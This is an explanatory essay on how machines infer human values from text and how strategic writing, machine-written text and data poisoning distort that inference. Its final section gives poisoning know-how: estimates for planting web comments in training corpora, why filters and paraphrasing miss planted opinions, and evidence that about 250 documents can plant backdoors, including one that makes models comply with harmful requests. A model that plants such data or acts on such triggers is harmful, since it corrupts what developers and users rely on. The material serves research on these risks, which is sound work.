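# How strategic writing and machine-generated text distort the written record from which machines learn human values

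## How machines learn values from what people have written

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that infer from evidence what people prefer or believe is right, and then act on those conclusions. Nobody knows how to write a complete, fixed list of objectives to give a machine instead, and a capable machine would pursue a faulty list as hard as a good one. Purchases, votes and the way people arrange their furniture are all evidence of what they want, but much of the evidence is in writing. The written record is the body of human writing that a machine can use as evidence of what people value. The learner, meaning the machine or the developer who trains it, has to infer human preferences from that record.

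The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gave the approach its best-known form, in three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell means "preferences" broadly. Imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to count as living it. Whichever life you would choose is the one you prefer, and the notion covers pizza toppings as well as the survival of the species. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests installing one moral code in every machine. When the editor Nathan Gardels objected that humanity has no agreed set of values to install, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field thought it had, as Gardels reports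 in *Human-Compatible AI*. He would rather have machines keep a separate, uncertain model of each person. (The literature uses the two words loosely, and "value learning" has stuck as the name.)

The third principle makes writing relevant. A machine cannot observe preferences directly, so Russell proposes that it learn about them from people's choices. Those choices depend on what people want, possibly in very complicated ways, and a preference that could never affect any choice, real or hypothetical, is probably not a preference. Writing a will or a letter of complaint is a choice, and writing also describes other people's choices and what others thought of them. In his 2023 talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell called the written record "a record of humans doing things and other people being upset about it". He notes in the book that even Sumerian accounts of copper traded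 for barley are some evidence of what people wanted and how much they wanted it.

The written record includes propaganda, fiction and politicians' pronouncements, so he advises treating communications as "moves in a game rather than as statements of fact". These games can reward either honesty or lying, and even honest authors can be wrong about themselves.

### The inference in one formula

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts the whole inference in a line:

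P(values | text) ∝ P(text | values) × P(values)

The last term, the prior, is the probability the learner gave to each candidate set of values before reading anything. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with those values would have produced this text. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probability of each set of values given the text.

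Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with given values would write a given text. Suppose a learner starts from even odds on whether a pamphleteer approved of the king, then reads his pamphlet praising the king. If admirers write such a pamphlet with probability 0.6 and opponents with probability 0.1, the probability of approval rises from 50 to 86 percent. Now suppose the crown jails its critics, so opponents write praise with probability 0.5. The same pamphlet then raises the probability of approval only to 55 percent. A learner that still uses the earlier likelihoods will arrive at 86 percent, and reading ten thousand more pamphlets will not correct the error, because it will misread each of them in the same way.

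Russell gives an everyday example in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. You see someone press buttons on a cash machine and take the money, and you conclude that they wanted cash. Then they step back and do it all again, and you notice a camera crew, so the same movements no longer show that they wanted cash.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive a likelihood by treating any piece of behaviour as a roughly rational choice from a set of options.

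P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option the person chose, and r is a reward function, which describes numerically what the person wants. ψ maps each option to the outcome it stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the learner finds out nothing. As β grows very large, each choice becomes proof that no other option was better. If someone tells a robot "Do not go over the water", the options are the other things the speaker could have said, and ψ maps each sentence to the routes that would satisfy it.

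Machines can infer preferences from language in small settings. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a teacher who knows which features of a task are worth points sends messages in ordinary language, and the learner updates its estimate of the teacher's preferences after each round. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses flight booking, where "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and also suggests that the customer likes the airline. Both experiments fix in advance who is speaking, to whom and why. A machine learning from a novel or a statute may not know these things, or what else the author could have written and what effect the author expected the text to have. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that cannot observe the options someone chose from may guess them wrongly and then infer the wrong preferences.

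Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never determines preferences, however much of it is observed. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, and showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A thousand pages in praise of honesty are thus equally consistent with an author who values honesty and writes accordingly, one who detests honesty and systematically writes the opposite of what would serve that preference, and one who wants nothing and writes from habit. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the second half of the proof shows that the explanation in which the author detests honesty is about as simple as the sensible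 one, and that some in which the author wants nothing are simpler. The learner therefore needs assumptions about how people turn wants into behaviour, which it cannot get from the behaviour itself.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner that wrongly assumes people are rational can end up further from their real preferences than if it had kept its prior. The paper also found that a learner with a correct model of people's irrationality can get extra information from it, since the particular way someone errs also depends on what they want.

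### How a language model absorbs values

Developers train widely used language models in stages. The models learn values along the way, without explicitly carrying out this calculation.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large general corpus, much of it web pages. The resulting base model has picked up language, facts and many voices and attitudes. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that improves particular skills by training on more specialised text, such as code and mathematics, mixed with general text. Post-training then determines which of the many voices the model uses to answer the user. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates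 examples of good answers, and continues with preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give answers that raters prefer.

Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and roughly 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They varied only the text about AI systems, then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, reduced that to 9 percent. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful,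 harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained without the added documents still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with them.

The effect differed between the two directions. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate only to 51 percent, and after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The results are also multiple-choice answers about how an AI should act, from fairly small models, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model learns what humans prefer.

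In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set them, often early in the run. The choice of training examples mattered a good deal. On immigration, one dataset raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, while another raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed the stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values.

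The two results are compatible. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary pretraining, and Tice and colleagues suspect that their post-training examples mostly covered kinds of bad behaviour other than those they tested. Post-training probably determines the answers it covers, while pretraining text still influences the others.

 

Preference optimisation often relies on a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as people would. Pretraining influences this model too. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models. Those built on Llama base models favoured words related to agency, and those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, even when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

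These methods do not estimate what people want. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and mixed the two sets of answers in eleven proportions to build training corpora. A model that estimates how opinion divides should reproduce the 70 to 30 split in a corpus divided that way. On the questions that the corpus covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than their training text. Letting the models reason before answering brought the proportions close to those in the corpus, though the answers still leaned towards whichever group supplied more of the text.

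There is a more basic gap between predicting text and inferring its authors' preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of what a person will do is not enough to determine that person's preferences. A model could predict every line of a propaganda sheet without determining whether its writers believed it. Good prediction may well require some internal representation of authors and their motives, but training rewards the model for predicting the next token, regardless of how it uses that representation.

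Imitation also leads a machine to adopt a person's desires and behavior instead of helping him get what he wants. In the 2023 talk, Russell says that a machine that learns he likes coffee should make him a cup, but a machine that imitates him will want to drink it. In the book, he describes an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine that studies the official's motives learns that he wants his children educated and looks for an honest way to help, while a machine that predicts his behavior learns to take bribes.

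### Who wrote the text, and for whom

Both routes from text to values usually rest on the mostly unstated assumptions that the author did not write for the learner and that the author was human. Writing for a learner is not harmful in itself. The teacher in the feedback experiment writes only for the learner, but gains when the learner gets the answer right, and people who write for a learner on the open web may not.

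Even where both assumptions hold, the written record has always been a biased sample of what people wanted. For most of recorded history, most people could not write, so the surviving text over-represents clerks, clergy and the rich. Censors removed some of what literate people wrote and frightened others out of writing such things. Publishers printed what they expected to sell or what a patron would pay for.

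People also misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). His best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where many people who disliked their governments supported them in public, partly because everyone else appeared to. A learner that had read only what East Germans published in 1988 would have had little basis for predicting the mass protests of 1989. In the formula, this is the same problem as the pamphleteer's, except that much of the pressure comes from neighbours and employers instead of the crown.

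These older distortions arose because people wrote with the police, the neighbours or the book trade in mind, without adjusting for how a machine would later interpret the text. A learner with enough historical information can try to correct for them, but correction is harder when authors anticipate it.

Three kinds of text break the two assumptions, and they leave different evidence behind.

Planted text is text that someone puts in training data to change a model's behaviour without the developer's consent. It is good evidence of what its author wants the model to do, but it gives little support to the claims it appears to make, because the author need not believe them.

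Sincere advocacy meant for machines is writing by people who believe what they argue and publish it partly so that future models will absorb it. The preferences it expresses are real, but its volume can mislead a model about how many people share them, because a hundred pages from one campaigner can look like the work of a hundred people who agree.

Machine-written text may express a view that no human author holds. It carries traces of the model's training and of what the person prompting it wanted, and those traces can be hard to see. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output took on that model's leanings even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. The models in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments probably learned their neutrality on immigration from another model too. The dataset that made them neutral consisted of real people's conversations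 with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model prone to noncommittal answers.

The categories overlap. A campaigner or someone planting text can have a model write the hundred pages. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents to change how their own models behaved. That text was machine-written and deliberately persuasive, but it wasn't planted, because the developers added it to the training data themselves.

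## What happens to the inference when authors write for the learner

Suppose a learner estimates public support for a policy by counting documents. It has 1,000, each by a different author, and 600 are in favour, so it estimates support at 60 percent. Then one advocate publishes 250 more documents in favour. The estimate rises to 850 out of 1,250, or 68 percent, though nobody's values have changed. If an opponent answers with 250 documents against, the estimate falls to 850 out of 1,500, or about 57 percent, which is also wrong. If the two keep publishing at the same pace, the estimate approaches 50 percent, regardless of what everyone else thinks.

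Even if the advocate is sincere, the learner uses the wrong likelihood when it treats each of the advocate's documents as independent evidence of what the public thinks. After the first document, the second was almost certain to agree with it whatever the public thought, so it should hardly change the estimate. A learner that knows who wrote each document can correct for this, but exaggeration within a single document is harder to correct.

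### Exaggeration and the weight given to text

*Muddled Information*, by the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), models people who know that an observer will draw conclusions from their actions. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can do something that looks better. The observer sees only the action. Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), adds an observer who chooses how heavily to rely on what it sees. In one of their examples, a website owner rewrites pages to climb a search ranking. The owner is already writing for a machine, and the model applies to value learning with little change.

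Let η be an author's true position on some scale, say how strongly they support a policy, and let x be the position their text expresses. The learner's estimate of η is βx plus a constant, so β is the weight it gives to the text. The author wants the estimate to be as high as possible, but exaggerating takes effort, and γ measures how easy the author finds it. The author therefore chooses x to maximise

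βx − (x − η)² / (2γ)

Raising x a little gains the author β per unit and costs (x − η)/γ per unit. The author stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = η + γβ

Authors exaggerate more when they find it easy and when the learner relies more on text. If the learner gave text no weight, authors would write honestly, but the learner would not use what they wrote.

The distortion matters mainly because γ differs between authors. If every author had the same γ, the learner could subtract γβ from each text and recover every position exactly, as an employer can discount references knowing that all of them are slightly too favorable. But suppose one author has a true position of 1 and an average γ, while another has a true position of 0 and a γ that is 1 above average. At β = 1, after subtracting the average distortion, the learner estimates both positions as 1. At β = 0.5, it estimates the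 second as 0.5 and can tell the two apart.

Now let η and γ each have a variance of 1, independently of each other, and let the learner subtract the average distortion. Measuring both from their averages, the estimate misses the true position by β²γ − (1 − β)η, so the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the real variation between authors that the learner ignores by giving text less than full weight. The second is the exaggeration that remains in the learner's estimate. It grows quickly with β because β affects both how far authors exaggerate and how much weight the learner gives to what they write.

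A naive learner sets the weight it gives to text using what people wrote before anyone was trying to influence the learner. That text was honest, so the weight is 1. Once authors start writing to influence the learner, its expected error is 1, the same as if it ignored the text and guessed the average position for everybody.

Suppose the learner notices the exaggeration and re-estimates. The best weight for text that authors wrote in response to a weight of β is 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 when β is 1. Authors who face a weight of 0.5 exaggerate less, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The estimates then move to 0.61 and 0.73 and eventually settle at about 0.68, where the learner and the authors are each responding optimally to the other. The error at this equilibrium is about 0.32.

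The learner can reduce its error further by announcing a lower weight and sticking to it. The best such weight is about 0.59, which gives an error of about 0.29. Splitting the error into two parts shows where the gain comes from.

| Weight on text (β) | Error from information the text no longer carries | Error from using the text badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores text) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (committed in advance) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
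| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At equilibrium the learner already makes the best use of the text it has, so slightly cutting the weight it puts on the text barely reduces its accuracy. The same cut makes authors exaggerate less, which improves all the text the learner receives. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight the learner can commit to is always below any positive equilibrium weight, not only for these numbers.

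The gain depends on the learner keeping its commitment. When authors respond to a weight of 0.59, the text they produce would justify a weight of about 0.74, so the learner always has a reason to break that commitment. If authors expect it to, they exaggerate accordingly and the gain disappears.

In this example the gain from commitment is also fairly small. Most of the improvement, from an error of 1 to 0.32, comes from accounting for the fact that authors respond at all. As long as ease of distortion is unrelated to true position, the best committed weight never falls below about 79 percent of the equilibrium weight, however easy distortion becomes. Commitment can matter far more when ease of distortion and true position are negatively related, as when sellers of poor products are the most willing to buy fake reviews. In the extreme case, the equilibrium is hardly better than ignoring the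 data, while a committed learner recovers true positions almost completely.

A single developer may not be able to make a useful commitment to underuse its training data. Frankel and Kartik compare the equilibrium to a competitive market, where a college that deliberately underuses test scores loses good students to its rivals, and applicants keep cramming because other colleges still rely on the scores. Developers who train on the same web are probably in the same position. *Muddled Information* adds that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed, because people then have more at stake in how they appear. Each new developer that learns from the open web may therefore make it slightly less informative for the others.

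How much weight text should get also depends on what the learner is trying to find out. In the same equation, x = η + γβ, γ can represent an author's eagerness to influence the result instead of skill at doing so. Someone learning human values would presumably like to know how much people care, and effort is evidence of that. Frankel and Kartik work out the case of a learner estimating a mixture of η and γ. With the numbers used here, once γ makes up more than about 38 percent of the mixture, the learner should give text more weight than in equilibrium instead of less. This complicates value learning, but it probably doesn't justify the naive learner's approach, because γ combines zeal, skill and budget, and a lobbying firm with a large staff therefore looks like a person who cares a great deal.

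The model also assumes that authors know β, but real authors have to guess it. How well they can guess depends on how their text reaches the AI system. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) is about publishers who edit their pages so that AI systems will cite them in answers, and a publisher can check the same day whether a page is cited. Someone trying to influence an AI model's training has to wait for the next model, and even then will struggle to tell what difference one text made.

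### What the learner has to know already

Frankel and Kartik's learner knows how widely authors vary in their positions and in their readiness to exaggerate, and in which direction they exaggerate. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn without this kind of knowledge. Their agent receives a reward signal in each situation it visits, but some unknown function may have altered the signal. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum.

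If the signals can be altered in any way whatsoever, the agent can guarantee almost nothing. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which good situations are bad and bad ones are good. The alteration is reversed too, so the agent observes the same signals in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and forgoes in one whatever true reward it collects in the other. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the truth. The pairing implies that no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent possible.

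The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, except that here the learner lacks a model of what happens to the evidence before it arrives.

Weaker assumptions are not enough, even for a careful Bayesian agent. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two situations give false readings, the agent can reach any situation, and at least half the situations are worth at least half the maximum reward. An agent that knew all this and tried to maximise true reward could still end up with nearly the worst possible result, because it settled on the situation that looked best and could not discover that its reading was false.

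The agent fails because each situation reports only on itself, so no other report can contradict an inflated one. Letting sources report on one another can fix this. If at most q sources are corrupt, more than 2q sources reporting on the same thing are enough (five when q is two), because the uncorrupted ones form a majority and agree. A single source that the learner knows to be safe is also enough.

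Work by Everitt and colleagues supports learning values from the written record. They rate stories, including news reports, novels and fairy tales, among the safest kinds of evidence, because a story can describe any situation and an agent can hear it from many sources. They rank stories above a plain reward signal and above watching one person act.

But Everitt and colleagues had faulty sensors in mind. It is reasonable to assume that only a few places in a house short-circuit a robot's reward sensor, but strategic authors choose q themselves and can raise it in response to how the learner counts. If a hoaxer publishes 250 false pages on a subject, a learner that counts pages needs more than 500 pages on it to be safe, while a learner that counts authors needs three authors. The theorem helps only to the extent that the learner can tell which sources are independent. Everitt and colleagues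 acknowledge that the selection of stories may introduce systematic bias, which their assumptions don't cover.

They also offer a defence, similar in spirit to Frankel and Kartik's underweighting, for an agent that has no extra sources. The agent picks at random among all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than picking the one with the highest. False readings tend to be the highest ones, so choosing at random makes the agent less likely to pick one. Under the same easy conditions, if 0.1 percent of situations are corrupt, this agent loses at most about 6 percent of the maximum reward.

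### When writing for the learner helps

Unlike the cases so far, in which the author's influence has only done damage, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies one in which it can help the learner. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Later work often calls this an assistance game. The human does better when the robot understands the reward, so the human has a reason to teach it.

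Their office-supplies example shows why acting naturally can inform a learner poorly. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If nobody were watching, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that knew nothing about the person's tastes beforehand would infer from this that they probably like staples much more than paperclips, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

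Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy does not, in general, have the human behave like an expert whom nobody is watching, and they tell designers to expect people to behave differently. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger games of this type. In these solutions, the human taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the human got more of what they wanted.

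Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is riskier for a learner to assume people are teaching than to assume they are acting literally. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and watches someone walk to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too. When it is, a literal person, who is just trying to get somewhere, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

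Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started from even odds and reads people literally, it assigns a probability of one third to grass being allowed. If it reads people as teachers, it concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion is far too strong if the walker wasn't trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game where the two sides share a payoff. From best to worst, the pairings are:

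1. a teacher whom the learner reads as a teacher
2. a teacher whom the learner reads literally
3. a literal person whom the learner reads literally
4. a literal person whom the learner reads as a teacher

A person who teaches does at least as well with a learner that knows it is being taught as with one that reads literally, because the first learner responds to the teaching in the best possible way. With a literal learner, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching is defined as doing no worse than that. A person who isn't teaching does at least as well with a literal learner as with one that assumes it is being taught, because reading literally is the best response to a literal person. So a learner that can't tell which kind of person it faces risks less by reading literally.

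They then tried both readings on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. The learner had to work out which colours lost points. Literal reading did better even on the participants who were trying to teach, though the difference for them was not statistically significant.

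Part of the explanation is that only 70 percent of the would-be teachers fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a literal person. In simulations, that mixture cut the pedagogic learner's accuracy to 90 percent. This drop is too small to account for the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. Giving the learner a model that predicted people's moves better did not help. They show with a small counterexample that a model can predict behaviour better but infer the goals behind it less accurately.

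### Teaching and manipulation

To influence a learner's conclusions, a teacher and an exaggerating author both depart from what they would have written if no learner were reading. But the teacher gains when the learner's estimate is accurate, while the author in Frankel and Kartik's model gains when it is high.

Milli and Dragan's advice also stops applying here. Their second step assumes that the person and the learner share a payoff, and that whatever the person does for the learner's benefit raises it. If the payoffs differ, a person can improve their own result by making the learner's worse, and literal reading becomes the naive policy with a weight of 1.

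The first step of the same proof shows that a teacher does at least as well when the learner knows that the text is a lesson. An exaggerator generally does worse when the learner knows about the exaggeration, because the learner will subtract the expected distortion and give the text less weight. An author's willingness to say whom they wrote for, and why, is therefore some evidence that they are teaching, although manipulators can also call themselves teachers.

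The advocate with 250 documents is sincere, and a learner that served only the advocate would learn what it needed from those documents. The conflict appears when the learner has to weigh the advocate's wishes against other people's, because even someone with genuine preferences can then gain by overstating them.

### One learner and many people

Researchers have analysed this conflict most fully for the raters whose judgements guide preference optimisation, especially its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

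*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining feedback from diverse raters let a rater gain by misreporting their preferences. One of its examples has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about wit and the second only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on wit and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like wit, this cancels out the second rater's preference, and B wins. The first rater's result rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. With more raters, one strategic rater can, in the worst case, wipe out almost all of the achievable benefit.

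Requiring strategyproofness can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable welfare, or 1 percent for 100 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which the only strategyproof rules are those that always follow one particular voter and those that always choose between the same two options.

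They get around this by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour separately. Their method estimates each rater's preferences, takes the median on each feature, and then chooses cautiously to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Exaggerating a report has little effect on a median. If five people report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average and the median are both 3. If the last person reports 500 instead, the average rises to 102 and the median stays at 3. Raters still have some incentive to misreport, because the method estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons, but this incentive shrinks as each rater labels more comparisons.

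In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels regardless of who gave them. They show that it becomes strategyproof when raters choose without noise and the training questions match those users ask later. The trained model then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a rater for each question and answers as that rater would. Raters cannot exaggerate their preferences because they can only pick one answer or the other.

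The drawback is that the lottery ignores how much people care. If a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the majority mostly gets its way, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit. They found this pattern largely absent from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers would have been worse off under the lottery than with a model that chose at random.

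*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is less reassuring about ordinary RLHF. It likens the usual way of pooling ratings to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, under which raters can gain by misreporting. It suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, explicit models of how raters disagree, and labels that carry more information than a simple choice. The two accounts probably differ over how the model turns votes into answers. Raters have no reason to vote tactically if the model answers in proportion to the votes, but they do if it always gives the top-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues found that trained models answer more lopsidedly than the text they learned from, so real training may fall between the two.

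All of these results assume that the developer has a list of raters and decides beforehand how much each one counts. The guarantee for the lottery holds only if a rater's weight does not depend on what they report. Nobody keeps such a list for the open web. A model that imitates its training text is in effect running the lottery over documents instead of people, so anyone can raise their chance of being drawn by writing more. The advocate with 250 of the 1,250 documents has a one-in-five chance.

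## Data poisoning aimed at a model's preferences

The learner in the earlier example read all 250 of the advocate's documents. Someone attempting data poisoning, which means planting text in training data, cannot assume that the model will be trained on every document. The text has to reach the corpus, change the model during pretraining, and still affect it after post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and text that easily passes one step can fail at the next.

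### From comment box to training corpus

Crawlers that collect training text copy readers' comments along with the articles above them, so anyone who can post a comment has some chance of getting words into a corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that chance. Earlier studies had looked mainly at a few known sources such as Wikipedia, which advocates also edit, but ordinary websites supply far more of the text. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment has passed the previous step:

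P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the share of web pages where outsiders can post. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training corpora, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them.

P(captured) is the probability that the comment survives when software reduces a page to plain text. To avoid spamming real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. Of these, 71.9 percent survived.

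P(not filtered) is the probability that the page then survives the filters that developers use to remove junk. Here they used the filters of Dolma 3, an openly published corpus. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4 percent of those, and a classifier that scores quality let through 47.1 percent of what remained. That leaves about 5.5 percent, so the whole calculation is

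0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. This is small, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. Getting 250 comments into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Nearly all of those attempts would end at once because the page has no comments, and the attacker would actually post about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider this within the reach of automated commenting.

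The true probability may well be lower. The 3.4 percent includes every page with comments, but in a breakdown by platform, fewer than a quarter of those pages let people post without an account. Counting only those would cut the probability to about 0.03 percent and raise the number of attempts to more than 800,000. Some sites also block bots or delete their posts, which a simulation on archived pages cannot measure. The filters come from one open corpus, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

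The filters do little to separate planted text from ordinary text. Of the pages with their ordinary comments, 7.2 percent passed, against 5.5 percent of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Because the filters judge whole pages, whether a comment passes depends mostly on the article above it. This is probably also why comments did not pass significantly more often after a language model had revised them over several rounds to get past the filters.

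Advertising failed as a way to plant text in training data, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. About 93 percent of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames that a crawler cannot read. The little text outside the frames came from Google's automatic suggestions or was stray code.

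Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Rewriting removed nearly all the strange text that attackers use to plant backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Random gibberish remained in 1.2 percent of documents, and trigger phrases attached to harmful exchanges remained in 6.7 percent. But claims that one company's product was better than another's remained in 65.3 percent. Paraphrasing removes strange text but preserves meaning, so it defends much better against backdoors than against planted opinions.

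### How few documents a backdoor needs

The target of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that linked an unusual phrase to gibberish. Models of every size trained with 250 of these documents wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but none did so reliably with only 100.

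The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Until then, researchers had usually described attacks by the percentage of the corpus an attacker would need to control, which implied that larger corpora were safer.

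Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, they planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger would make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

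The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

The figure also does not carry over directly to comments, which are much shorter. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, whereas 250 comments of 37.5 words each come to about 12,500 tokens. The 190,000 attempts would therefore get 250 comments into a corpus, but whether comments that short would plant a backdoor is untested.

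In an older study of whether poisoning persists through later training, Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues, this work suggests that gibberish backdoors persist through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they could not test how the attack's effectiveness changes as corpora grow.

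In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through a longer post-training process on clean data. They again poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, and tried each test prompt 32 times. Their most successful backdoor fired at least once on 13 percent of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent in one with 1.7 billion and 93 percent in one with 4 billion. A different kind of trigger reached only about 10 percent in the largest model, and its rate fell to 1.4 percent when they poisoned only 0.0005 percent of the text. Survival is therefore far from guaranteed, but the trend with size is a bad sign for commercial models, which are much larger. Hu and colleagues leave open whether anything more complicated than a fixed string would last as well.

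### Why values are harder to move

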